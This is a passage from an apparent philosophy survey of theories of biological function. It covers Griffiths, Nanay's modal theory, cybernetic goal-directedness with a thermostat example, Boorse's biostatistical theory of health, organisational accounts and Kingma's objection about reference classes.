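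On this distinction, each kidney has the role of filtering blood, and a physiologist can establish this without asking what would happen if the kidney were missing. A claim about advantage has to specify the alternative. In the sooty wood, speckled wings have an advantage over plain white wings and a disadvantage compared with dark ones. Neither is *the* advantage of speckled wings, so we don't need to decide what "without" them means in general.

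When Tinbergen asked about survival value, he was already asking whether a process promotes survival better than slightly different processes would. Griffiths adds that the alternatives should be biologically plausible, meaning that they already exist or might easily evolve. Wouters allows a wider range of alternatives. In his studies of physiology, he finds biologists comparing an actual trait with imaginary ones that could never have competed with it because they would not work at all. Such a comparison can show why an organism needs something like the trait it has, even if natural selection never acted on the difference between the real trait and the imaginary ones.

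Advantage is a poor substitute for function in general, because it depends on what the alternatives happen to be. Suppose a sooty wood contains only speckled and plain white moths, and then a dark mutant appears. If a biologist measures the contribution of speckled wings against their best existing rival, the mutant's arrival lowers it from 0.10 to −0.20, although the wings hide a moth as well as before. It would be strange to say that they had lost the function of concealment. Wouters can say that their role has not changed. But an item can also have a role in a capacity that does the organism no good. Griffiths gives the example of an oncologist who studies what the p53 protein does in the growth of tumours. A theory that treats functions as roles therefore needs a way to select the capacities that matter.

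Bigelow and Pargetter's hierarchy of parts gives them a partial answer. They could treat the two kidneys as one system, compare a body that has the system with a body that lacks it, and then give each kidney the function of contributing to the system's work. Comparing a trait with its rivals would then explain why the trait has its particular form, but would not determine whether it has a function. The moth's wings remain awkward for this proposal, because Bigelow and Pargetter would still have to specify which colour counts as having no colour.

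### Griffiths's forward-looking evolutionary perspective

Griffiths selects the capacities that matter by appealing to evolution, but not to the evolutionary history of any particular species. He starts with a problem Millikan raised. Kangaroos digest grass and burn in bushfires, but physiologists study their digestive system and not their "combustion system". Examining a kangaroo's tissues would not show which process is functioning and which is an accident. Functioning and accident can be hard to tell apart in practice. For more than a century after people first observed sperm in 1678, some investigators thought they were parasites. Millikan answers that the history of selection determines which processes count as functioning.

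Griffiths objects that this leads to a regress if biologists need the history first. To show that selection favoured oddly shaped sperm because they obstruct the sperm of rival males, a biologist has to show that such sperm did this in ancestral males and that those males left more offspring as a result. If the biologist can do that without knowing what selection had favoured in still earlier males, biologists can analyse living males in the same way without knowing their history. Otherwise, the biologist has to study the earlier males first, and their ancestors before them, without end.

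Laboratory practice gives some support to this argument. In 2002, researchers showed that a stretch of RNA in the bacterium *E. coli* helps control the gene it comes from by binding a small molecule. According to Griffiths, they discussed evolution in their paper only to note that it had conserved key elements of the mechanism, which may therefore be very old. They gave no account of what selection had favoured and did not need one to find out what the RNA does.

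Griffiths concludes that an organism's biological functioning consists of all and only the parts and processes that contribute to its capacity to survive and reproduce, as the best current theory of evolution understands that capacity. Anatomists and physiologists can discover functions in this sense by examining and experimenting on living organisms, even if they believe that God created every species last week.

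They still need evolutionary theory to know what to look for. In the small Australian marsupial *Antechinus stuartii*, the males' immune systems collapse after a frenzied mating season and all the males die. This makes sense as part of a strategy for leaving offspring, though not as a way of staying alive. A subtler example is the kakapo, a large flightless parrot from New Zealand. Conservationists gave the birds extra food and were dismayed when most of the chicks were male. This looked like bad luck until they considered a hypothesis from the 1970s that well-fed mothers can leave more descendants by producing the sex whose number of offspring varies more, usually males. The excess of males then looked like part of the birds' functioning, and the conservationists recognized this by using a general theory rather than the kakapo's own past.

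A defender of the selected-effects account can answer that the regress concerns how biologists discover functions, not what functions are. Chemists had to find samples of water before they could learn that water is H₂O, and biologists may similarly have to find out what a part does before they can learn which of its effects selection favoured. This reply defends Millikan's theoretical definition well, but it does not defend the stronger claim that physiologists rely on selection history to decide what to study.

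Some of Griffiths's listeners defended the stronger claim by suggesting that biologists begin with a hypothesis about past selection. He replies that a biologist who knows nothing yet about a part's form or activity has no reason to guess one selection pressure over another, but can look for the kinds of contribution to survival and reproduction that similar parts make in other organisms. This seems right as a description of research, but it leaves open whether physiologists who call such a contribution a function are using the word in a distinct sense or treating present benefit as evidence of past selection.

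### Nanay's modal theory

Nanay ties a trait's function to what the trait *would* do if things were slightly different, not just to what it does now or is likely to do. He first argues that the selected-effects account, the propensity theory and Walsh's account all explain the function of one heart by the effects of hearts in general, and so need a way to determine which things are hearts. If a heart is whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular. Shape can't settle which things are hearts, since a badly malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent groups too much together, because an eagle's wing shares its origin with the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

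This argument is stronger for hearts than for moths, because Walsh can sort wings into dark and speckled by looking at them, without mentioning function. Griffiths would also resist it for body parts, since he thinks biologists identify bones and genes by common descent and use function for broader groupings such as "wing".

Nanay's solution is to define the function of an individual trait without mentioning any others. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, and it is closer to the actual world the more it resembles it. Nanay also measures benefit by inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives as well as its own. Doing F is then a function of an organism's trait at a given time if and only if

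1. there are relatively close possible worlds in which the trait does F at that time and thereby contributes to the organism's inclusive fitness, and
2. some of these worlds are closer to the actual world than any world in which the trait does F without contributing to it.

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because in the closest worlds where it pumps, the pumping helps. Under condition 2, not every imaginable benefit creates a function. Nanay's left foot could serve as a paddle, and in some possible world this makes him a famous swimmer with many children. But in much closer worlds he paddles with it and his fitness stays the same, so paddling is not a function of his foot. Nanay accepts that it may be a function of the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps's feet.

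The choice of environment now depends on which worlds count as "relatively close", and Nanay lets this vary with what someone is trying to explain. A person's eyes still have the function of seeing when the bedroom is dark, because a world where the light is on is close enough to count. If all the photons in the universe had disappeared, a world with light in it probably would not count. Some explanations keep the trait as it is and vary its surroundings, while others keep the surroundings and vary the trait. Concealment is likely to be a function of a speckled moth's wings in a sooty wood under either kind of explanation, because the wings would conceal the moth, and so help it, if the bark were clean or if the wings were dark.

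In *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, Artiga (2014) objects that the modal theory attributes functions too easily. Biologists disagree about whether the eyespots on butterflies' wings frighten predators, draw attacks away from vulnerable parts of the body or attract mates. Each effect would help a butterfly in some close possible world, so the modal theory counts all three as functions and leaves biologists little to investigate. Nanay can reply that someone's explanatory purpose may rule out some of these worlds. Artiga then asks whose purpose counts. If anybody's does, a heart might lack a function simply because of what someone wants to explain. If only scientists' purposes count, the theory risks circularity, since scientists are interested in certain effects partly because they already regard them as functions.

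Artiga also argues that the theory denies functions to many traits that people think have them. If a person's retina and optic nerve are both damaged, then in the closest worlds where the retina responds to light, the nerve is still damaged and the response does no good. Condition 2 fails, so responding to light is not the retina's function. Nanay might exclude worlds with damaged nerves as irrelevant to the explanation, but he would also have to change condition 2, because his definition restricts only the worlds in which the trait helps and compares them with *any* world in which it acts without helping. Bigelow and Pargetter avoid this problem by treating a healthy body as the retina's natural habitat.

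The modal theory also has trouble distinguishing vestigial traits from malfunctioning ones. Artiga compares a kiwi, whose ancestors flew, with a sparrow whose wing is badly malformed. Neither bird can fly, and he supposes that the possible worlds in which each can fly are about equally distant from the actual one. The theory then implies that either both wings have the function of flight or neither does, although biologists would say that the kiwi's wing has lost that function and the sparrow's still has it. Nanay cannot reply that other sparrows fly, because he set out to define a trait's function without referring to other traits of its type.

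## What the contribution is to: goal-directed systems and biological goals

Bigelow and Pargetter, Walsh and Nanay all measure what a trait contributes to survival or fitness. A kidney also contributes to many other things, including a person's weight and the income of kidney specialists, and a theory of function needs a reason to ignore those. Cummins let the investigator choose which contributions count. Goal-contribution theorists think that some systems have goals of their own and that a function is a contribution to such a goal, so the choice isn't up to the investigator. Their theory therefore needs a good definition of a goal. The definition can't mention desires or intentions, since plants have neither, and a person's kidneys filter blood whether or not the person wants them to.

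### Goals without minds

The best-known definition came from weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap between the present state and a goal. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote a short paper about purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

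Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, describe an object only from the outside, by the changes it makes in its surroundings and the events that affect it. They call its behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship is purposeful in this sense. A clock is not, because its hands are not heading for any final position, even though somebody made it for a purpose. A gun is not purposeful either, since its owner can fire it at random.

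The torpedo works by negative feedback. Signals from the target indicate how far off course the torpedo is, and the steering gear uses them to reduce the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour under this kind of control. They allow that some purposeful behaviour lacks it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is over too quickly for the snake to correct.

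Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, writing between 1950 and 1979, looked for the pattern of behaviour that such machines share with animals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises what their accounts have in common as two conditions. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if the system compensates for a certain range of disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon's hunting meets both conditions, because the falcon heads for its prey from anywhere in the field and changes direction when the prey runs.

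Braithwaite was interested in the variety of environments in which a behaviour reaches its goal. Sommerhoff defined adaptation by what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Nagel gave a more formal definition, which Tugby's *Teleology* sets out in detail. Let S be a system, E its environment and G a state that S can be in. Several variables describe the parts of S, and another describes E. Suppose that S is in G, and that a change in one variable would take S out of G if all the others stayed the same. Nagel calls such a change a primary variation. S is "directively organized" with respect to G if, for some range of primary variations, its parts change in ways that keep S in G or return it to G.

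The definition doesn't mention purposes, and an experimenter can test whether a system meets it without knowing what any of its parts are for. This matters for a theory that defines functions by goals, because nobody could apply the theory if identifying the goal required already knowing the parts' functions.

### A thermostat, variable by variable

Take a room with an electric heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C. The goal state G is a room temperature within about half a degree of 20. Four variables matter:

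- the outdoor temperature, which belongs to the environment;
- the room temperature;
- the position of the thermostat's switch, which a metal strip closes when the room cools to 19.5 °C and opens when it warms to 20.5 °C;
- the output of the heater, which is 3 kilowatts when the switch is closed and zero when it is open.

Suppose the room loses 0.1 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 °C outdoors, a room at 20 °C loses 1.5 kilowatts, so the heater has to run half the time. Then the outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C. If the heater still ran only half the time, the room would cool to 10 °C, so the fall in outdoor temperature is a primary variation. Instead, the room cools faster whenever the heater is off, the strip closes the switch sooner, and the heater takes longer to warm the room enough for the switch to open again. The heater ends up running 83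 per cent of the time, which makes up for the extra loss.

| Outdoor temperature | Share of time the heater runs | Average room temperature | Room temperature if the heater always ran half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 17% | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| 5 °C | 50% | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| −5 °C | 83% | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| −15 °C | 100% | 15 °C | 0 °C |

The thermostat is persistent because it compensates for changes in the weather. It is also plastic, because on a cold day the room ends up at about 20 °C whether it starts at 12 °C or at 26 °C. But it can do this only within a range of outdoor temperatures. Below −10 °C the heater can't keep up even if it runs constantly, and on a hot day the system can't cool the room. A system that also had an air conditioner could work in more kinds of weather, and on Nagel's view it would be directively organized to a higher degree.

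### Boorse's definition

Boorse (1976), in *Wright on functions*, used goals of this kind to define what it is to perform a function. A thing X performs the function Z, in the pursuit of a goal G by a system S at time t, if and only if

1. X is doing Z at t, and
2. X's doing Z is making a causal contribution at t to the goal G of the goal-directed system S.

In the thermostat, X is the metal strip, Z is closing the switch when the room is cold, S is the whole heating system and G is a temperature of about 20 °C. The switch also clicks when it closes, but clicking is not one of its functions because it does nothing to keep the room warm, just as the thump of the heart does nothing to keep an animal alive. Frederick Adams, another goal-contribution theorist, pointed out that requiring a goal also rules out some effects that worried Cummins's critics. The moon causes the tides, but moving the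 sea is not its function unless doing so contributes to the goal of some system.

Boorse defines what it is to perform *a* function, which a thing can do once and by luck. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs the function of protecting the soldier carrying it, and a rock can perform the function of a coffee table for one afternoon. *The* function of a thing is usually something it does more regularly, so stopping bullets is not the pocketbook's function. Tugby explains that, for Boorse, the difference depends largely on how often the thing makes the contribution. If a mutant organ blocked viral infections throughout one man's life, Boorse would find it natural to call blocking them the organ's function in that man.

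When a bird eats insects, it helps itself survive, but it arguably also helps its species and its genes persist and keeps the number of insects steady. Eating insects can have a function in each of these systems if the system really has the corresponding goal. A biologist who speaks of *the* function of eating insects usually has one of these systems in mind without saying so. Function claims are therefore relative to a system, but they don't depend on anyone's interests, provided that the system's goal is a fact about the system.

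Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, argues that Boorse's theory needs much expansion on what counts as a goal-directed system and on when a thing *has* a function rather than merely performs it. Boorse defines goal-directed systems mostly as Nagel and his predecessors did, and those definitions face several well-known objections. For organisms, he bases having a function on what is statistically normal in a species.

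### Boulders, marbles and pendulums

Plasticity and persistence also seem to fit things that have no goals. A boulder rolling down a hill reaches the bottom from many starting points and despite many bumps. A marble in a bowl returns to the lowest point whichever way someone pushes it. If these were goal-directed systems, the curve of the bowl would have the function of bringing the marble back.

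Some philosophers accept that the marble is goal-directed. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so the marble might have less of it than a homing missile. Bedau objects in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that so many things settle into a resting state that the term would apply to nearly everything and distinguish nothing. He adds that the account would assign the wrong goal to a faulty system. If a fault made a thermostat hold a room at 30 °C whatever the weather, 30 °C would count as its goal and the thermostat would not count as faulty.

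In *Health and Functional Efficiency*, Hausman (2014) replies to the boulder example by counting a system as directively organized only if its persistence depends on details of its structure and not merely on laws of nature. The structure of the hill does not explain why the boulder keeps heading for the bottom, so the hillside is not directively organized. The thermostat's behavior does depend on its structure, since wiring the switch backwards would make the heater run when the room was hot.

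This reply works less well for the marble, whose return depends on the shape of the bowl. Bedau makes this point against a similar condition of Nagel's, which requires the variables that disturb a system to be independent of those that restore it, except for the balance that the system itself brings about. Nagel's example is the governor of a steam engine, a device with spinning arms that adjusts the steam supply to keep the engine's speed steady. Without a connection to the engine, the governor's arms can be in any position at any engine speed, because no law of nature links the two. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble, since nothing returns it to its place after a push if the bowl is shattered. So the marble and its bowl pass Nagel's test, and by the same reasoning they appear to pass Hausman's.

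Bedau tries several other versions of the condition. One requires at least two independent forces to restore the system to its goal. This fits the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But it also fits a pendulum with a steel bob hanging over a magnet, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the centre. Adding a requirement that the two forces be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds directly only to the blood.

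Requiring negative feedback looks more promising. The thermostat contains a part that registers the room temperature and controls the heater accordingly, whereas nothing in the bowl registers where the marble is. The two also differ in where their energy comes from. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour "passive" if all its energy comes from the immediate input. The marble rolls back with energy from the push that displaced it, but the heater does not get its energy from the cold. However, requiring feedback ties goals to one kind of mechanism. It also needs a definition of "registers" that does not mean "has the function of measuring", or the account of functions would be circular.

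Bedau blames the failures on the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. Value would distinguish a steady supply of water in the blood, which is good for the mammal, from a marble's resting at the bottom of its bowl, which is not good for anything. Boorse can't adopt this solution because he thinks it is a mistake to tie the concept of a goal closely to what is good or useful.

### Goals that a system never reaches

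Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but corrects its course too strongly. It overshoots by more each time, until it misses the light altogether. They compare it with a patient whose cerebellum is diseased. When he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The patient and the machine both have a goal, but neither reaches it from any starting point.

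A definition of goal-directedness that requires success implies that a system that fails to reach a goal never had that goal. One that doesn't require success must specify which goal a failing system has. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat's behaviour so far is compatible with waiting for a mouse and with waiting for something else.

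The claim that a cat would catch a mouse if one appeared does not explain what it means for the cat to be waiting for a mouse. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if somebody put one down, but it is not waiting for cream. Tugby adds that if its owner offered it salmon just as the mouse came out, the cat might ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one until then. The claim could be revised to say that the cat would catch the mouse *if nothing interfered*. But Tugby argues that it is hard to say what counts as interference without either listing endless possibilities or defining it as whatever stops the cat from reaching its goal. The second option makes the definition trivial.

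Tugby shows that definitions of ordinary dispositions face the same kind of counterexample. Suppose we define a live wire as one that would send current through anything that touched it. A wire can be live even if a safety device would cut the power at the moment of contact. The propensity theory also relies on dispositions, so it has no advantage over goal-contribution accounts here. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real power of certain systems, which explains what they would do but can't be defined in terms of what they would do. The cat could then have a definite goal, though we would still need a way to discover what it is.

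The difficulty is less serious for a theory of biological function than for a theory of goals in general. To say what the heart is for, a biologist needs to know what organisms with hearts are directed towards, not what a particular cat was waiting for on one occasion. Healthy animals constantly correct their temperature, blood pressure and water content, and usually succeed, so there is plenty of evidence that they tend to stay alive, even though they all eventually die.

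### When goals conflict

Boorse takes an organism's highest goals to be survival and reproduction, but these can conflict. A female octopus starves to death while she tends her eggs. In Hausman's example, removing an octopus's optic nerves lengthens her life. It is then unclear whether the nerves were working well, since they had helped her reproduce but shortened her life.

Hausman replies that one should judge how well a part functions separately for each goal. The octopus's nerves function well for reproduction and badly for survival, and he is content to leave open which outcome is healthier overall. He thinks the highest goal from the standpoint of evolution is inclusive fitness, the transmission of genes like the organism's own. A prairie dog that gives a warning call lowers its own chances of surviving and reproducing, but the behaviour is working as it should because it promotes inclusive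 fitness. Survival and reproduction are usually good approximations to this goal, and Hausman also regards them as goals in their own right.

Hausman applies the same approach to the smaller systems inside an organism. The kidneys have the goal of removing waste from the blood, and their parts can serve this goal well or badly even if the person could manage with one kidney. A malignant tumour can also be a system with a goal. Hausman accepts that its blood vessels may function very efficiently with respect to the tumour's growth while shortening the patient's life.

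On the propensity theory, feeding the tumour is not a function of these vessels. A goal-contribution theorist who wants the same result has to explain why the patient's goals take priority over the tumour's. Goal-directedness alone can't explain this, since a tumour may grow as persistently as the patient's body maintains itself.

### Goals that organisms must pursue

In 2017 Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a goal-contribution account that does not derive an organism's goals from its being a goal-directed system, and Piccinini developed it in 2020. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini explain the change by saying that goal-directedness seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's parts to have functions. The tumour illustrates why it may not be sufficient. It may not be necessary either, because a dying animal's body may no longer be able to correct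 changes in its temperature or blood pressure, but its kidneys are still performing their function if they filter its blood.

The new account begins with what populations of organisms must do in order to continue existing. Dong and Piccinini list four goals:

- survival, which means staying alive and maintaining internal structure;
- development, or growing to maturity;
- reproduction;
- helping others, who may be offspring, relatives or unrelated organisms, including members of other species.

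Organisms spend energy on these goals. A biological function is a contribution that traits of a certain type regularly make to one of these goals. Piccinini's account doesn't have to explain why a marble lacks a goal, because marbles are not organisms and don't belong to populations that would die out. Organisms that fail to reproduce aren't a problem for the account either, because an organism's goals depend on what organisms like it must do, not on what it achieves. Populations face the same demands whatever their past, so the hearts of creatures in Bigelow and Pargetter's five-minute-old world would have functions.

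Adding helping to the list accounts for both the prairie dog's call and the honeybee worker's sting, which protects her colony more than herself. Boorse's two goals account poorly for the sting if they refer only to the individual bee.

But helping fits the argument for the list less well than the other three goals do. A population can last only if some of its members survive, develop and reproduce. Honeybees would also die out if they stopped helping each other, but some solitary animals lay their eggs, leave them and help nobody. Help for other species is a further problem, because a dog's blood regularly feeds ticks, yet feeding ticks is not a function of the blood.

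Dong and Piccinini could answer that the dog is not *pursuing* the welfare of ticks. This seems right, but they would then need to explain what pursuit is in organisms without minds, which Nagel's definition was meant to do. Alternatively, they could count only help that the helper's own population depends on. This would include a flower's nectar, which feeds the bees that pollinate the flower, and exclude the dog's blood. Helping would then be a means for the population to survive and reproduce, and not really a separate goal.

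The account distinguishes functions from side effects by whether they serve one of the four goals. Neurons transmit signals and also produce heat. Dong and Piccinini say that only the signalling is a function, because the heat is incidental. But if brain heat regularly helped a small mammal stay warm enough to live, their definition would make producing it a function too, though perhaps a minor one.

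### Artefacts and their users

Goals can explain the functions of artefacts in two ways. A thermostat or a homing missile may itself be a goal-directed system, and its parts then have functions because they contribute to its goal. A coat peg is too simple to be goal-directed, but Tugby says that pegs and fridge magnets perform functions when people use them to pursue their own goals. In Boorse's definition, the system S is then the person, the goal G is keeping the coat off the floor, and the peg contributes to G by holding the coat.

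The goal-contribution account doesn't refer to the maker's intentions or to any history of selection. A new gadget can have a function the first time its inventor uses it, which Dong and Piccinini count as an advantage over the selected-effects account. But the contribution has to be real. A gambler's lucky charm doesn't perform the function of improving her luck, however firmly she believes it does, though it may perform that of calming her nerves.

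A machine's goal can also differ from its builders' goal. Tugby reports Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 case of a weapon that turns out to be organized to kill innocent people, against its designer's wishes. Its guidance system contributes to the weapon's goal but not to the designer's. Anyone who asks what the guidance system is for has to specify whose goal they mean.

Users' goals are usually intentions, so this explanation of artefact functions relies on minds. That is fine if the aim is only to explain the functions of artefacts such as coat pegs. It is less satisfactory for philosophers who want to explain all talk of purposes in other terms, because an intention is already a kind of purpose. They would have to show that people's intentions can be understood as goals in something like Nagel's sense.

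### Self-maintenance as the end

Organisational accounts of function are based on the mutual dependence between a living body and its parts, which their defenders call organisational closure. An animal's heart helps to keep its body alive, and the body supplies the heart with the food and oxygen it needs. A thermostat lacks this kind of dependence, because it keeps a room warm but the warmth does not help to maintain the thermostat.

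Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, who defended an account of this kind in 2009, compare organisms with simpler things that maintain themselves. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that it burns, and its heat draws in fresh oxygen. It therefore helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence. But it has no distinct parts that do different jobs, so there is nothing in it to which one could assign a function. On their account, a trait has a function if and only if

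1. it contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system,
2. that organisation in turn produces and maintains the trait, and
3. the system is differentiated, which means that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

An organism's goal is to maintain itself, and nobody has to choose that goal. An organism that stopped maintaining itself would cease to exist, so what its parts do matters to it, whereas a marble's position doesn't matter to the bowl it sits in. Mossio and colleagues describe the goal states of such a system as the stable states through which it can exist. Tugby therefore thinks their account fits naturally within a goal-contribution theory.

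Sperm are a problem for organisational accounts because a male animal's body produces them, but they do nothing to maintain that body. Male *Antechinus* die after their only mating season and would probably live longer if they did not breed. Sperm therefore seem to fail condition 1, although fertilising an egg is obviously their function. One response is to define function separately for reproductive traits, but this makes "function" ambiguous.

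Saborido, Mossio and Moreno prefer to keep one definition. They argue that parents and offspring belong to a larger self-maintaining organisation that outlasts any individual. Sperm help maintain this organisation by producing the next generation, and the males of that generation produce sperm in turn.

The reply gives the right result for sperm, but it makes closure a looser notion. The heart and lungs of one animal depend on each other, whereas a father's body does not usually depend on his sons. One body passes on a kind of organisation to another, and this organisation persists across the generations. If that counts as self-maintenance, organisational theorists have in effect added reproduction to the ends that functions serve. Dong and Piccinini regard the two approaches as mostly compatible for a similar reason. They equate self-maintenance with survival and development, and say that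 an organisational account that leaves out reproduction and helping could be a component of their own account.

Garson objects that organisational accounts assign too many functions. The conditions require a trait to help maintain the system that maintains it, and a disorder might do that by accident. Suppose a man's irrational fear of open spaces keeps him at home, which happens to save him from being run over on the dangerous road outside. His brain produces the fear, and the fear helps keep him alive, which allows it to continue. His body is as differentiated as anyone else's. The fear therefore appears to meet all three conditions for having the function of protecting him from traffic, but a psychiatrist would call it a disorder.

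Organisational theorists could require a closer connection between the trait and the way the organism maintains itself. In later work, Mossio and Leonardo Bich trace the purposiveness of organisms to regulation, an organism's control over its own processes. Requiring a connection to regulation might exclude some accidental benefits, but fear does regulate behaviour, so it isn't obvious that the requirement would exclude this one. Garson considers several attempts to restrict the account and thinks that none succeeds.

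The man's fear is a problem for Boorse's account as well as for organisational accounts, since it also contributes to his survival in Boorse's sense. But Boorse can say that the fear performs the function of keeping this man away from traffic, even though this is not the function of such fears in human beings. Organisational theorists could adopt the same distinction, but they would then have to consider what fear usually does in other people as well as the man's own self-maintenance.

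## The biostatistical theory: normal function as the typical contribution

Boorse needed a way to establish what a part does in general, so that he could separate what a fear does for one man from what such fears do in human beings. A year after publishing his definition of function, he provided one in the theory of health set out in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse 1977). The paper starts from the medical commonplace that health is the absence of disease, and tries to define disease without presupposing a notion of health. Roughly, a part of the body is diseased when it contributes much less to survival and reproduction than such parts typically do. Philosophers of medicine call this the biostatistical theory. It is also a theory of malfunction, because it explains without appeal to past selection how a damaged heart can fail to perform its function.

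### Boorse's four definitions

1. A *reference class* is a natural class of organisms that share a uniform functional design, namely an age group of one sex of a species.
2. The *normal function* of a part or process is the contribution that it typically makes, in members of the class, to their own survival and reproduction.
3. A member of the class has *health* if each of its internal parts is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, at least as efficiently as is typical.
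4. A *disease* is a type of internal state that lowers one or more of these functional abilities below typical efficiency.

Boorse compares organisms within classes of the same age and sex because no single standard fits a whole species. Healthy infants produce no sperm or eggs, and healthy adults' skeletons have stopped growing. But variation alone does not create a new class. Human blood is typically A, B, AB or O, so all four types are normal in every class.

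Boorse's definition of normal function turns his general notion of a contribution to a goal into a claim about a population. The lens of the human eye has the function of focusing light on the retina, even though some people have cataracts, because the great majority of lenses do focus light and help their owners by doing so. One lucky accident, such as a pocketbook stopping a bullet, cannot create a normal function. Boorse calls all the typical contributions in a class, taken together, the species design. This design is a statistical composite, and there may be no frog that matches its species' design in every detail.

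This gives the right results for both the diseased heart and the cave fish's cyst. A heart that barely pumps still has the function of pumping, because most hearts in its owner's class pump well. The cyst does not have the function of seeing, because no member of the species sees with one.

Health requires readiness because most parts work only on certain occasions. Blood clots after a wound, for example, and a haemophiliac who never gets hurt still has a disease because his blood is not ready to clot. "Efficiency" here means how well a process serves survival and reproduction, not how much of the process there is. An overactive thyroid gland produces more hormone than usual but performs its function worse, because its function is to produce the right amount. A part can be healthy while working better than is typical, as a distance runner's heart does.

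Boorse uses "disease" broadly enough to cover broken bones and gunshot wounds. He points out that if injuries were not diseases, a person could be dead and still count as perfectly healthy. He later preferred the term "pathological condition". He also added a clause that counts limitations caused by the environment as diseases, to cover conditions such as lung irritation from polluted air that may affect a whole population. Because his standard of normal function depends on age, a decline that is typical of old people and comes from within the body is not a disease. Some medical sources disagree, and Boorse leaves this as an anomaly that his theory does not explain.

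### A standard without values

Boorse rejects the view, held by many writers on medicine, that calling a condition a disease means judging it undesirable or saying that doctors should treat it. He thinks such judgments cannot explain which conditions medical textbooks list as diseases. Being short can lower a person's quality of life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox is a disease even though catching it could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic.

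Species-typical function better explains which conditions count as diseases. Everyone needs both insulin and vitamin C, but human bodies typically make only the insulin. A diabetic who takes insulin every day therefore still has a disease, whereas someone who eats enough fruit does not have scurvy. People have night blindness if they see badly in the dark compared with other people, not compared with cats.

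The theory also has to compare people part by part. Imagine two men who cannot lift a heavy weight. One has ordinary muscles. The other was once very strong but now has Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands secrete too little. The two are equally limited and may mind it equally. Boorse can distinguish them because only the second man's adrenal glands work much less well than is typical.

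For Boorse, a biologist can discover whether someone has a disease by measuring what parts contribute and how much they usually contribute. He concedes that biologists' interests partly determine which goals matter, and he takes the goals of individual survival and reproduction from physiology textbooks. But what contributes to a chosen goal is a matter of fact.

### One patient's kidneys

Doctors assess kidneys by their filtration rate, the millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. To use invented figures, suppose that the rates of women aged 30 to 39 form a bell curve with a mean of 105 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 12. Suppose also that "below typical" means more than two standard deviations below the mean. The cut-off is then 105 − 2 × 12 = 81, and about 2.3 per cent of the class fall below it.

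A woman of 35 has a kidney filtration rate of 76. This is (105 − 76) ÷ 12 = 2.4 standard deviations below the mean for her class, and only 0.8 per cent of the class have a lower rate, so her kidneys are abnormal. A woman of 72 with the same rate would have normal kidneys, because older women's kidneys typically filter more slowly.

| Reference class | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Share of class below 76 | A rate of 76 is |
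|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 30–39 | 105 | 12 | 81 | 0.8% | abnormal |
| Women aged 70–79 | 80 | 13 | 54 | 38% | normal |
| Women aged 30–39 with an inherited kidney disease | 70 | 15 | 40 | 66% | normal |

The calculation assumes that, in this range, a higher rate serves a woman's survival better, because Boorse's definitions compare efficiencies rather than raw measurements. Thorell makes this explicit in *Health and Disease between Naturalism and Normativism*, using a similar example about the heart of a woman aged about forty. The relevant comparison is between how well her heart's pumping contributes to her survival or reproduction and how well typical hearts in her class do so.

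Boorse would not accept the table's last class. If he did, the 35-year-old woman could count as healthy as soon as her doctors found that she had inherited a kidney disease.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

Kingma (2007) argues in *What is it to be healthy?* that Boorse has no value-free reason to reject reference classes such as unusually heavy drinkers. Their livers work badly by ordinary standards but normally for the class, so the drinkers would count as healthy under his theory. Boorse cannot reject the class on the ground that its members have diseased livers, because he needs reference classes to define disease.

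Boorse defines a reference class as a *natural* class with a *uniform* functional *design*. Kingma argues that none of these words separates the classes he wants, such as the sexes and age groups, from groups of people with a disease. Diseases occur in nature, just as the sexes do. Requiring natural classes to be common would exclude queen bees and admit short-sighted people. People with the same genetic syndrome can be as uniform as people of the same age. If "design" means what is written in the genes, Huntington's disease is a design just as being male is. If it means what natural selection maintains, it seems to include sickle-cell anaemia, and Boorse in any case denies that evolution is relevant to physiological function.

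To show how much depends on the choice of reference class, Kingma imagines a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only in also dividing people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, though he adds that this doesn't make it bad or mean that anyone should treat it. (The American Psychiatric Association had stopped classifying it as a disorder in 1973.) On the rival theory, homosexuality is normal for its class. Both theories accept the same biological facts, so Kingma concludes that those facts cannot determine which theory is right.

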